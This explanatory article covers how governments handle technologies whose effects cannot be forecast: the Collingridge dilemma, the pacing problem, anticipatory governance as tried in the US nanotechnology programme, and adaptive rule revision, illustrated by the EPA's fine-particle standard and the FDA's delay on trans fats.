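# Anticipatory governance, adaptive governance and sunset clauses for technologies that resist forecasting

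## Why is it hard to govern a technology nobody can forecast?

Anticipatory governance, adaptive governance and sunset clauses are three ways of governing a technology whose effects nobody can reliably forecast. Anticipatory governance means building the capacity to imagine many futures, consult the public and shape a technology while it is still being developed. Adaptive governance uses rules and institutions designed to be revised as evidence arrives. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Governments have faced this problem with genetic engineering, the internet and new financial products, and now face it again with artificial intelligence (AI).

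### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known statement of the problem comes from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the British scholar David Collingridge. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects and still be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold together, because a technology is easy to change only early on, before its effects are known. Later writers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

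Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but they could not foresee air pollution, lead in petrol, dependence on a fuel that runs out, or the car's effects on social life. Those effects are now well known, but they are slow and expensive to change.

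The dilemma is that information about a technology's effects is missing early on, while the power to change it declines later. Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that many effects appear only once people have deployed a technology at scale and adjusted their behaviour to it. Power declines partly because technologies come to depend on each other, so changing one means changing many. A country that gives up the petrol car, for example, must also deal with its filling stations and repair trade. People with a stake in the technology also organise to keep it. The result is lock-in, where a technology or rule has become too costly or too well defended to change. In *Keep it complex*, Stirling (2010) cites the QWERTY keyboard, the VHS tape and the light-water nuclear reactor as cases of one option crowding out the others, but he does not think the winning option was inevitable.

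Forecasts can make lock-in worse. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) summarises Collingridge's account of a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners assumed generous growth in demand, just in case, and expanded supply to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply by using more, which made the forecast look sound and the case for smaller and more varied sources of power look weak.

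Control is still possible. Parson shows that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well. The dilemma is also much more severe for some technologies than for others.

### Collingridge's remedy

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, against more pessimistic readings, that Collingridge did not think his dilemma was insurmountable. Most people who cite him leave out what he proposed to do about it. Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation often invoke the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work.

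Collingridge thought that most attempts to escape the dilemma went wrong by trying to predict better. One such attempt was Bayesian decision theory, in which the decision-maker assigns a probability to each outcome and picks the action with the best expected result. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people are always liable to error, and he argued that in a technology's early days they do not even know what the possible outcomes are. So he turned to the power half of the dilemma. Since mistakes are certain, he argued, people should choose technologies and decisions that they can correct cheaply. He called a decision "corrigible" if people would quickly find out that it was wrong, the error would do little damage in the meantime, and fixing it would cost little.

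Some concrete features make a technology more corrigible. Many small units are easier to change than a few large ones, and low fixed costs mean that less money is lost when a choice turns out badly. Short lead times, independence from specialised infrastructure and keeping several rival designs alive also help. Collingridge checked such features against system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. Large, inflexible systems like these may be cheaper to run if the original decision was right, but abandoning a mistaken one is very expensive.

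Flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and Croy's criticism starts from there. In 1908 nobody had the foresight or the instruments to monitor air pollution from cars, so nobody could have estimated what monitoring would cost. A car maker could not have known which path was the most corrigible, or how much to spend on being able to turn back. The unforeseen mistakes might also be rare or trivial, and then the money would be wasted. In an emergency, such as the search for a cure for AIDS that Croy mentions, a faster and less flexible course can be the reasonable one. He concluded that corrigibility needs some prediction to justify it, and that developers should pursue some corrigible options without insisting that every option be corrigible.

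Collingridge's partial answer was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how outside events will affect it. This seems right, since an official comparing one giant plant with a hundred small ones does not need a theory of what might go wrong to see which would be easier to scrap. But she cannot say how much more the small ones are worth without at least a rough idea of how bad the mistakes could be. Judging flexibility therefore reduces the amount of forecasting a government needs, but does not eliminate it.

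Collingridge wrote mainly about technologies, but his reasoning also applies to the laws that govern them. Adaptive rules and sunset clauses are both attempts to make a statute easy to correct.

### The pacing problem

Lawmakers face a second difficulty, the pacing problem, which people often confuse with the first. It is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) found two causes for this gap. Computing power and biological knowledge had been growing exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to react than they were some decades before.

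One of the book's examples comes from United States air quality law. Congress tied its requirements for cleaning up ground-level ozone pollution to the ozone standard then in force, with no allowance for a new one. But the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to upgrade that standard periodically, and once it did, enforcing the old requirements as written would have been absurd. In other cases, no law is passed at all. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*, Marchant (2021) recalled discussions from 15 years earlier in which some participants insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. When he wrote, the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

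The quick adoption of digital products matters for the Collingridge dilemma because it can shorten the period in which a technology is still easy to change. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, reports that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half years, and ChatGPT two months. These figures measure how fast a product spreads, not how fast it changes.

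Some of the lag is deliberate. The American Academy of Actuaries, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, points out that regulators who rush to write rules for every new invention will waste effort on those that fail, and may write bad rules for those that survive. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes a choice between premature regulation and endless study, and considers premature regulation more damaging. By contrast, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public bodies cannot wait for definitive proof of every risk from AI, so they should act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure of, watch the results and revise.

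Faster lawmaking can narrow the pacing gap, but it leaves the information half of the Collingridge dilemma unchanged. Even a legislature able to pass a flawless statute overnight would not have known in 1908 what to write about cars. In the ozone case, by contrast, Congress had every reason to expect a new standard, because it had provided for one itself, yet it still passed a law that could not accommodate it.

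### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance and deep uncertainty

"Nobody can forecast it" can mean several different things, and a method that works in one case can fail badly in another. The economist Frank Knight drew the basic distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), between "Risk as a known chance" and "true Uncertainty", which nobody can measure.

A motor insurer deals with risk in this sense. It cannot tell which customers will crash this year, but it can estimate from its records how many will, and it sets premiums accordingly. Someone opening the first café on a quiet street faces uncertainty. The owner knows the café may thrive, scrape by or close within months, but has no record from which to work out the odds.

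Under ignorance, the list of possible outcomes is itself incomplete. Stirling cites the propellant gases once used in aerosol cans as a case of outright surprise. The gases seemed inert and harmless, and people bought the cans with no idea that the propellant could thin the ozone layer, high in the atmosphere. Because the harm had not occurred to anyone, no one had estimated its probability.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or other interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the various outcomes are, or how to value them. A family deciding whether to buy a house on a low-lying coast and leave it to the grandchildren faces this kind of uncertainty. Experts differ over how far the sea will rise and how likely a serious flood is. The family may also disagree about how much danger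 a sea view is worth, which oceanographers cannot settle.

Official advice can make deep uncertainty look like ordinary risk. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many of them gave tiny margins of error, or none. Across all 63, the results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one study would have seen a seemingly precise figure without learning that equally respectable studies contradicted it.

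When the odds of different outcomes can be estimated, it is sensible to "predict then act" by choosing the policy with the best expected result. RAND researchers argue that under deep uncertainty this approach leads to overconfidence and to policies that fail when something unexpected happens. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) propose that analysts ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. They call a policy robust if it performs tolerably well in most of those futures, even if another policy would do better in the most likely one.

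### Three approaches and three questions

Anticipatory governance, adaptive governance and sunset clauses each deal with a different part of this difficulty. They differ in when lawmakers make the rule, what causes it to change, and what the law becomes if nobody acts.

| Approach | When do lawmakers make the rule? | What causes it to change? | What happens if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory governance | Preparation starts while the technology is still forming; a binding rule may come later or never | New scenarios, public consultation and early signs from research | The technology develops under whatever law already exists |
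| Adaptive governance | Early, as a first version | Evidence from monitoring, a scheduled review or a trigger | The current version stays in force, unless a trigger changes it automatically |
| Sunset clause | At any stage | The arrival of a set date | The rule ends |

Anticipatory governance, in the first row, involves preparation more than rule-making. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, lists its tools as horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change), trend analysis and scenarios. Some authors also use the term for predictive regulation, in which binding rules are written in advance for a specific forecast harm. Predictive regulation depends much more on the forecast being right.

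A trigger is an observable event or measurement, fixed in advance, that sets off a change in the rules. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) recommends building such a mechanism into AI law by collecting data on outcomes and setting clear thresholds. The sunset clause in the third row is easy to mistake for a review clause, because both can contain the same date and the same duty to report. A review clause requires a law to be re-examined by that date but leaves it in force if nothing happens, whereas under a sunset clause the law expires.

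A government can combine these approaches. Marchant and colleagues' book lists sunset clauses, periodic mandatory reviews and adaptive management among its suggested remedies for the pacing problem, and a single law can include a forecast, a trigger and an expiry date. Suppose a city council forecasts that delivery drones will be noisy, so it caps the number of flights over each district. If injuries exceed a stated number per million flights, the cap immediately falls by half without a new vote. The whole scheme expires after five years unless councillors renew it.

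A proposal in the Harvard JOLT Digest, an online law and technology publication, would have legislators pass AI laws now for several possible futures, with different rules taking effect depending on what AI turned out to do. Any such scheme is limited because drafters can write rules only for futures they have thought of. An expiry date helps somewhat with the futures they missed, because legislators must vote again to keep the law, whatever has gone wrong. But if the legislature is too busy or too divided to vote, good rules will lapse along with bad ones.

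All three approaches differ from the precautionary principle and permissionless innovation, two better-known positions on new technology. The precautionary principle supports restricting a technology that may cause serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. Permissionless innovation presumes that people may try new things freely until someone demonstrates harm. Both positions concern how strict a government should be at the outset, whereas the three approaches concern how it prepares, revises or ends its rules, strict or lax. A government that favours permissionless innovation can therefore still scan for trouble, set triggers for revising its rules and put an end date on the freedom it grants.

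## What does anticipatory governance do, and does it depend on forecasts?

The scholars who developed anticipatory governance deny that it depends on forecasts. They came to it from technology assessment, the practice of studying how a new technology may affect society. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1974 to 1995. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, criticized such offices because they tended to start work only when politicians asked and were separate from the laboratories. Because of this separation, they could advise society on living with a technology but had little influence on what scientists made.

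Guston and Sarewitz wanted social scientists to work alongside natural scientists from the start. The social scientists would study how people had responded to comparable inventions, map which laboratories were working on what, and follow public hopes and fears through surveys and media coverage. They would also bring scientists and members of the public together to discuss where the research might lead. The name "real-time" means that all this happens while the research is under way.

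One of their examples was the artificial zeolite, a crystal whose tiny pores can capture particular pollutants. Early work suggested that people might one day release such crystals into dirty air to clean it, and anyone nearby would breathe them in. A survey at that stage could show whether the public would accept this, before chemists and investors had committed years to the idea.

Guston and Sarewitz also sketched an idealised exercise. Assessors write a scenario, S, for where a laboratory's work may lead. The laboratory's researchers discuss it with members of the public, and the discussion produces two variants, S′ and S″. The researchers talk these over with colleagues and perhaps choose a different research question. Everyone records what they did in interviews or diaries, and the assessors watch whether events turn out like S′ or S″ instead of S. Guston and Sarewitz hypothesised that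 such discussions would change research decisions, and they considered this testable. Testing it is difficult because a laboratory can drift away from S for many other reasons, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the discussions.

Oddly, the same article dismissed anticipatory governance by name, arguing that innovation is largely unpredictable and "thus not subject to anticipatory governance". There, the term meant governing by forecast. The article favored taking small steps, watching the results and adjusting, and it pointed out that building codes and emergency plans protect people from hurricanes that nobody can predict far in advance. But hurricanes are an easy case because there is a long record of what they do to houses, whereas nanotechnology had no such record.

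Six years later, Guston and three colleagues adopted the term and gave it a different meaning in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008). The paper described an ability to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape the issues presented by emerging technologies" (quoted in Selin, 2014, *Negotiating Plausibility*), and explicitly distinguished this from forecasting. In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Guston (2010) defended the new meaning by appealing to the Latin roots of "anticipate", which refer to taking something into possession beforehand. He related the word to "capacity" rather than to "predict". On this view, society should acquire in advance the ability to manage a technology while it still can.

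### What the nanotechnology programme did

These scholars got a chance to try the method on nanotechnology, the design of materials and devices at the scale of atoms. In 2003 Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. It set up research on how nanotechnology affects society, required the large federally funded research centres to address those effects, and called for regular public input into decisions. The Act also required scientists to integrate social concerns into their research, but did not define what that meant.

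The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that pays for academic research, then funded a Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, which Guston directed. The agency had planned to give a single centre about $13 million but split the money between two universities, and Arizona State received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010. To fit the budget, the centre dropped two of its four planned research themes, including environmental health and safety, which was probably the most useful to a regulator. For comparison, Guston and Sarewitz put federal spending on nanotechnology at more than $400 million in the 2001 fiscal year.

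The centre's work consisted of foresight, engagement and integration. For foresight, its staff drew on the scientific literature to write short scenes of several plausible futures. Nanotechnology researchers checked the scenes for technical mistakes, and the centre circulated them for discussion in classrooms and elsewhere. It also held scenario workshops, including one with a laboratory developing a table-top device to detect disease from a little blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appeared. Guston reports that the workshop led researchers to change the focus of their work, but he does not say what the new focus was.

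Engagement means a two-way exchange between researchers and the public. The centre's most ambitious attempt was the National Citizens' Technology Forum in spring 2008, on nanotechnology and human enhancement. The organisers followed the Danish consensus conference, in which a panel of ordinary citizens studies a technical question, hears from experts and writes its conclusions. They held panels in six places in the United States and connected them partly online. Guston concluded that high-quality deliberation is possible on a national scale, and that lay people can reach discerning judgements about an emerging technology. He acknowledged reasonable concerns about the online part and the demands on participants. His summary focuses on how well the process worked and doesn't include what the citizens recommended.

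Integration brought social scientists and humanities scholars into the laboratories. Laboratory ethnographers normally observe and explain, but in the Socio-Technical Integration Research project, ten doctoral students also learned a common method for intervening, by collaborating with the scientists they observed and assessing the results. The project coordinated twenty such studies in North America, western Europe and East Asia. Guston reports that scientists and engineers typically became more aware of their own choices, laboratory practice changed, and contact with the visiting researcher continued afterwards. He does not say how many of the twenty laboratories changed their practice, or how large the changes were.

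A smaller project on ethics teaching shows more clearly what these conversations were like. A team joined a laboratory group's ordinary meetings five times in one semester and discussed the ethical worries its members raised. Most of these concerned the treatment of the group's research animals, many of them primates. Preliminary evaluations suggested that the visits, which didn't rely on scenarios about the distant future, shifted the discussion and the members' outlook.

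Guston argues that the three activities must run together. Citizens need scenarios to deliberate about, and a social scientist in a laboratory needs to know what citizens value.

Guston reports that the programme changed research focus, laboratory habits and people's awareness of what they were doing. He names no regulation or commercial product that changed as a result. These results are modest, and they come from his own summary as the centre's director. MacFarlane, a critic of this literature, observes that it has typically concentrated on the perceived benefits of assessment led by social scientists. But the centre's job was to demonstrate the method, and Guston openly acknowledged the remaining gap when he asked who would run a citizens' forum "with the goal of directly influencing policy".

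### The two meanings of the term

Guston and his colleagues use scenarios and insist that they do not predict, whereas Winter and Bullock (2026) use "anticipatory governance" to mean predictive regulation. If a scenario proves wrong, the participants have lost some time and perhaps looked in the wrong direction. But firms must keep obeying a binding rule even when the forecast behind it was wrong and the harm it addresses never arrived, while the harm that did arrive may be unregulated.

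Even this division is a simplification, because Muiderman distinguishes four approaches to anticipatory governance. One is to plan for probable futures to reduce risk, and another is to prepare for a range of plausible futures. The third is to use imagined futures to mobilise people behind alternatives, and the fourth is to examine the political effects of talking about the future.

Official bodies have widened the term in another direction. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) is a policy paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy democracies. It has five elements:

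- embedding values throughout the innovation process
- enhancing foresight and technology assessment
- engaging stakeholders and society
- building regulation that is agile and adaptive
- reinforcing international cooperation in science and the making of norms

Foresight and engagement are also central to Guston's version. The OECD treats agile and adaptive regulation, which is adaptive governance, as one component of anticipatory governance. A government that says it practises anticipatory governance may therefore mean that it writes scenarios, that it revises its rules often, or both.

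The overlap is larger still in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (Ahern, 2025), which divides the subject into regulatory foresight, experimentation and learning. The experiments include pilot regulations and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products for a limited time under supervision and relaxed or guided rules. A regulator that learns from a sandbox and rewrites its rules is doing what adaptive governance recommends. Ahern names Australia, Canada, Estonia, Finland and Singapore among the pioneers, but adds that many governments that claim to be agile are still at an early stage and have few tangible results.

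Ahern's reasons for acting early also differ from those of the nanotechnology scholars. She worries a good deal about regulation lagging behind innovation and holding back investment and new markets. The Arizona centre was more concerned with who gets to shape a technology and for what ends. The same scenario workshop could serve either purpose, but the participants would probably differ.

### Nordmann's objection and Urueña's reply

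The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues that the scholars in Arizona have not escaped prediction, because they still want knowledge of the future, though of a weaker and more tentative kind. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he agrees that it is always good to be prepared, but he thinks preparation does not require such knowledge. Firefighters train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear power station, and learner drivers are taught to expect a child running after a ball. Versions of these events have happened before, so the trainees are learning about the world as it is.

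He contrasts this with a technology that would need a string of scientific breakthroughs, such as a machine that reads minds. Nobody could say what it would do to privacy without knowing how society had changed by the time it existed. Its users would have grown used to it and might hold different values, so judging it on their behalf would be paternalistic. Nordmann treats rising sea levels differently because they extend a trend that people can already measure.

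From this he draws two warnings. The first is that looking ahead can distract people from what is already happening. Policymakers and technology assessors expected the latest science to decide the future mix of energy sources, he writes, and while they looked ahead, they failed to notice the rise of fracking. Fracking, which extracts oil and gas by fracturing rock, was not a new idea. The second warning is that scenario work feeds an illusion of control, as if experts could design history. He sees even the wish to solve the Collingridge dilemma, by finding the right moment to intervene, as a symptom of that illusion.

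Nordmann's fracking example is weak evidence against scenario exercises. It shows that experts missed a change already under way, but he offers no evidence that the exercises were the cause, and officials who had never attended one may have missed it too. A decent search for early signs of change would include old techniques that were becoming cheaper. His distinction between trends and breakthroughs is more useful. Much of the harm from cars came from more and more people driving machines that already existed, so a government could study much of that harm as a trend, without imagining a transformed world.

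Urueña (2022) replies in *Responsibility through Anticipation?* that Nordmann has criticised only one kind of anticipation, which the founders of anticipatory governance had already rejected. Urueña distinguishes four modes of anticipation by how people use a picture of the future.

| Mode of anticipation | How people treat the picture | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictivist | As what will probably happen | Taking an umbrella after reading the weather forecast |
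| Strategic | As a target to reach or avoid | A roadmap for a research programme |
| Exploratory | As one of several plausible or desirable possibilities | Scenarios for a public discussion |
| Critical-hermeneutic | As evidence of what its makers assume and want | Examining who promotes a vision of nanotechnology, and why |

Nordmann's objections apply directly to the predictivist mode. They apply less to exploratory work, which succeeds if it improves decisions today, whether or not its scenarios come true. They hardly apply to the critical-hermeneutic mode, which is entirely about the present. Urueña points out that Nordmann favours this last kind of work but does not call it anticipation. Nordmann also approves of imagining alternative worlds, provided that people judge whether they would like to live in them and do not present them as possible futures.

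The disagreement is therefore partly about a word, but Urueña concedes that strategic and exploratory exercises can go wrong in the ways Nordmann describes, by treating one scenario as settled, drawing attention from the present or encouraging a false sense of control. Whether they do depends on who takes part and how they run the exercise, and he says only close study of actual exercises can settle the question. He also notes that what participants learn from foresight is often poorly monitored. His reply shows that anticipatory governance can avoid these faults in principle, but not how often real workshops avoid them. Guston concluded in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) that bringing in people who previously had no say may not be a complete solution, but can help to steer technology towards more humane ends. That modest conclusion fits this evidence better than a stronger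 claim would.

The method still depends slightly on forecasting, because someone has to judge what could happen when deciding which futures are worth discussing. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has to predict which future will happen or assign probabilities. When the Arizona centre had researchers check its scenes for technical errors, it relied on their sense of what was possible. Guston admitted that the idea of plausibility was underdeveloped, and the centre started a separate project on it. Urueña adds that participants settle what counts as plausible partly by negotiation, so the more powerful ones may prevail.

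### Can it bind anyone?

Guston uses "governance" to mean much more than government. His list of options between doing whatever is technically possible and banning it includes licences, liability, patents, treaties, standards, testing, codes of conduct, education and protest, and he counts the laboratory as a place of governance too. The list is reasonable, but a scenario workshop or a citizens' panel cannot issue a licence or award damages. Scientists can agree to restrain themselves for a time, as molecular biologists did at the Asilomar conference of 1975, but companies that don't take part have made no such commitment.

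The nanotechnology programme had one binding element, the 2003 Act, which obliged federally funded centres to study social effects and consult the public. The provisions that Guston describes did not oblige any company or agency to act on the results. A funder can go further by refusing to renew a grant, but it has this power only over the people it funds. It can also withdraw its own support, and when Guston wrote, the scheme that paid for the Arizona centre was due to end.

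Guston saw the difficulty and looked to patent law for a model. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allowed American universities to profit from patents on their research, and the prospect of licence income changed how they behaved. He wrote that anticipatory governance would need similarly strong incentives and political coalitions to put them in place, but he did not identify either.

Without them, the method works best where some authority already has a decision to make. In Phoenix, state law required the city to draw up a long-term plan. Two of the centre's researchers worked with the planning department through a graduate course, wrote scenarios of urban development and consulted residents by neighbourhood. They brought what they had learned, including ideas about nanotechnology, into the discussions of the plan. Guston does not report whether the plan's text changed, but the scenarios reached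 planners who had to produce a plan and had the power to use them.

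## How do adaptive rules change, and how often do they in practice?

An adaptive rule can change when an official decides to revise it, when a scheduled review falls due, or when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Such changes are rare in practice. American presidents have told agencies to re-examine their old rules since the 1970s, yet a survey of such efforts found only five programmes that both gathered new evidence and used it to revise their rules.

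### From ecosystems to regulation

Adaptive governance grew out of adaptive management, a method for looking after rivers, forests and fisheries. *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management* (Craig and Ruhl, 2014) traces the method to a 1978 book edited by the ecologist C. S. Holling. Agencies at the time handled environmental problems one at a time, as if the rest of the ecosystem would stay the same. Holling's group argued that ecosystems keep changing, partly in response to the management itself, so managers should watch the results of every policy and be willing to change it. Fisheries researcher Carl Walters was another early theorist.

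Suppose a river authority wants to release more water from its dams to help the fish. It sets a release schedule and writes down what would show the schedule to be wrong, such as no increase in young salmon after three seasons. It counts the fish before it starts to get a baseline. Then it releases the water, continues counting, and compares the counts with its forecast. Based on that comparison, it keeps, adjusts or abandons the schedule, and then repeats the cycle.

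This approach differs from ordinary trial and error because the authority writes down the test in advance. An authority that never said what would count as failure can explain away any result. Supporters disagree about how actively to experiment. Some would vary the releases on purpose to test competing theories about the fish, while others rely more on models and observation.

Adaptive management suits dams because operators can close the gates again within hours. Craig and Ruhl recommend it where a system is changing and poorly understood, managers can control it, and a mistake is unlikely to do permanent damage. Regulators have since borrowed the method for pollution, medicines and finance. Revision is harder in these fields because a regulator changes what other people must do, whereas a river authority adjusts its own gates.

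### Discretion, schedules and triggers

An official with discretion can revise a rule fastest, because she can act as soon as evidence arrives, but she can also ignore it. Since 1946, American law has let affected groups petition an agency to amend a rule. The agency can still decline, but it must give reasons.

A review schedule forces officials to reconsider a rule even when they would rather not. It can also make them wait for the next review when they already have the evidence, unless the law allows them to act early.

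An automatic trigger changes a rule without an official having to decide whether to change it. Social Security payments in the United States, for example, rise with a price index without a new vote in Congress. This works because Congress knew in advance what to measure and how the payments should respond.

Flood planners combine schedules and triggers in adaptation pathways, which set out a sequence of possible measures and the conditions for moving from one to the next. England's Environment Agency published one such plan, Thames Estuary 2100, in 2012 to protect London from storm tides. The planners assumed that the sea would rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100 but wanted the plan to cope with as much as 2.7 metres. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the flood defences, and reviews the plan periodically.

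Each measure in a pathway works only up to a certain sea level, and its replacement may take decades to build, so officials must decide on the replacement well before the sea reaches that level. If a new barrier would take 30 years to build and the sea is rising by one centimetre a year, they must decide while the sea is still 30 centimetres below the limit. If the rise speeds up to 1.5 centimetres a year, they must decide at 45 centimetres below it. They can therefore time the decision using the measured rate, without settling today how high the sea will be in 2100. In its 2023 update, the agency brought forward the raising of defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by fifteen years, to 2050. But a government short of money can still put off the decision after the trigger is reached.

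### The 2010 survey

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that committed in advance to re-evaluating their policy from scratch and made a systematic effort to produce new knowledge for that re-evaluation. They called this combination planned adaptation.

Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review existing rules. Only Bush's 90-day review in 1992 left a public record of what the agencies did, and even one of his party's senior advisers on regulation later found it hard to name specific changes that resulted from it.

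McCray and colleagues started from a lawyers' summary of that review, which covered nearly 40 agencies but yielded only eleven usable cases. They found twelve more by asking administrative lawyers, agency staff and others, and added nine government-wide initiatives, for a total of 32. They then dropped more than half of the cases, either because they could not confirm that the case had happened or because it had changed only paperwork. Six of the dropped cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, with no sign that anyone had done so.

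Some of the remaining programmes changed rules without first studying their effects. Others studied their rules but did not use the findings to change them. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule. Five programmes both studied the effects of their rules and changed the rules in response.

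| Programme | What sets off a review | Who assesses the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards | A five-year schedule | Scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), checked by an outside committee |
| Aviation safety | An accident or near miss | The National Transportation Safety Board |
| Medicines already on sale | Reports of adverse reactions | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
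| Human nutrition guidelines | Once about every five years, now whenever sponsors can be found | A panel at the National Academies |
| Animal nutrition guidelines | Now whenever sponsors can be found | A panel at the National Academies |

The survey doesn't show what share of all American rules adapt. Its 32 cases were initiatives already reported as attempts at revision, so the share among ordinary rules is probably much lower than five in 32. The count also depends on judgement. In the talk *Lessons of the Past*, Oye (2016) listed only four cases from the same survey, which still makes planned adaptation rare. That list left out aviation and medicines and included a review of radiation standards.

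McCray and colleagues also noticed that the push for planned adaptation came from outside the agencies. In 1975, for instance, Congress made the aviation safety board fully independent after cargo doors on some DC-10s failed in flight and critics charged that the aviation regulator had resisted the board's recommendations. The board investigates crashes but does not license aircraft, so it has less reason to defend earlier licensing decisions.

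### The fine-particle standard

The most complete example of planned adaptation is the EPA's limit on particulate matter, the tiny airborne particles commonly called soot. The Clean Air Act requires a limit that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety. In 1977 Congress also required the agency to review the science and the limit every five years, a detail added at the last minute in a compromise between the House and the Senate.

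In each review, EPA scientists summarise the research and an independent committee checks their work. Policy officials then consider whether to recommend a change. The head of the agency decides, but must explain any important departure from the committee's advice.

The reviews changed what the agency regulated. At first it focused on visible black smoke and limited the total weight of airborne particles. Studies then linked the harm more closely to small particles, so the agency turned to those under 10 micrometres across and later to those under 2.5. One of these studies followed more than 8,000 people in six American cities and adjusted for smoking, age, weight, education and exposure at work. In Oye's chart of the results, the risk of death rises with the amount of fine particles in a city's air.

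Congress gave the EPA much more money for particle research than the agency had requested, and the National Academies helped direct a ten-year programme at the questions that would come up in the next reviews. The answers mattered because particle control accounted for roughly two-thirds of the estimated benefits of all the federal regulation the White House budget office had counted, though the uncertainty is very large. The office attributed about three-quarters of those benefits to clean air rules, and another estimate credited particle control with 90 per cent of that share.

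The EPA often missed its five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. Even so, by the time of the survey it had adjusted the particle standard three times since 1980.

The standard's recent history is more political. Vargas (2026) recounts in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* that the first Trump administration completed a review in 2020 and kept the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. The scientific committee had split over whether to lower it. The Biden administration reopened the question in 2021, without waiting for the next scheduled review, and added newer studies to the evidence. The EPA had by then replaced the committee's members, and the committee now agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. The agency lowered the limit to 9 in 2024.

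After the next change of president, the EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the agency's own rule, arguing that an early revision required the same thorough review as a scheduled one. The court refused in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). It held that the Act requires a review every five years and separately allows the agency to revise sooner, and that demanding a full review each time would stop the agency from responding promptly to new science.

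A lawyer at the firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the ruling also helps the present EPA, which can now use the same short route to reconsider the limit. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced that business groups and 25 states had asked the Supreme Court to take the case (*U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule*, 2026). In their petition, from the Kentucky Attorney General, the states challenge both the EPA's power to revise the limit early and the bar on considering costs when it does.

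The lower soot limit has little effect until the EPA names the areas that exceed it, because only then must states write plans to clean up their air. Measurements averaged over three years show which areas exceed the limit, but an official still has to act on them. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026), a federal court has ordered the agency to name the areas by February 6, 2027.

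The standard counts as a success because it has followed the science over four decades, though slowly. Politics has still influenced the decision since 2020, despite the schedule and the research budget. But the schedule and budget forced each administration to deal with a public body of evidence, and the court held the EPA to that evidence.

### Trans fats

Oye uses trans fats as an example of a rule that stayed in place after evidence against it appeared. In the 1970s American medical advice favoured these industrially hardened fats over animal fats, and in 1976 the FDA classed them as "generally recognized as safe". In 1993 *The Lancet* published a large study of American nurses that linked trans fats to heart disease. Eight years later John Graham, the White House's head of regulatory review, wrote to prompt the FDA to act. The agency required labels in 2003, and by 2013 it had declared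 the fats unsafe and moved to ban them.

Oye estimates that the delay caused 7,000 to 30,000 extra deaths a year. If acting promptly would have removed the fats from people's diets, even the lower figure amounts to 70,000 deaths over the ten years between the nurses' study and the labels.

Researchers had produced the knowledge, but the FDA had no deadline for checking its 1976 judgement against their findings. A deadline might not have been enough, since the EPA missed many of its own. But if the FDA had missed one, campaigners could have sued, which is how several of the EPA's overdue reviews began.

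### Slow procedure and legal certainty

Before issuing a rule, an American agency must usually study its likely effects, invite public comment and prepare for a lawsuit. Craig and Ruhl argue that this process encourages agencies to put everything into one large decision, defend it in court and never reopen it.

Many agencies that claim to practise adaptive management therefore follow a diluted version, which critics call "a/m lite". They promise to adapt without saying what they will change or what would make them change it. For example, developers who destroy wetlands must often restore others in exchange, and the Army Corps of Engineers requires them to have an adaptive management plan in case the restoration goes badly. But the rules leave a local engineer to work out the response if problems arise. Walters himself wrote in 2007 that adaptive management had been "radically less successful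 than one would expect from its intuitive appeal".

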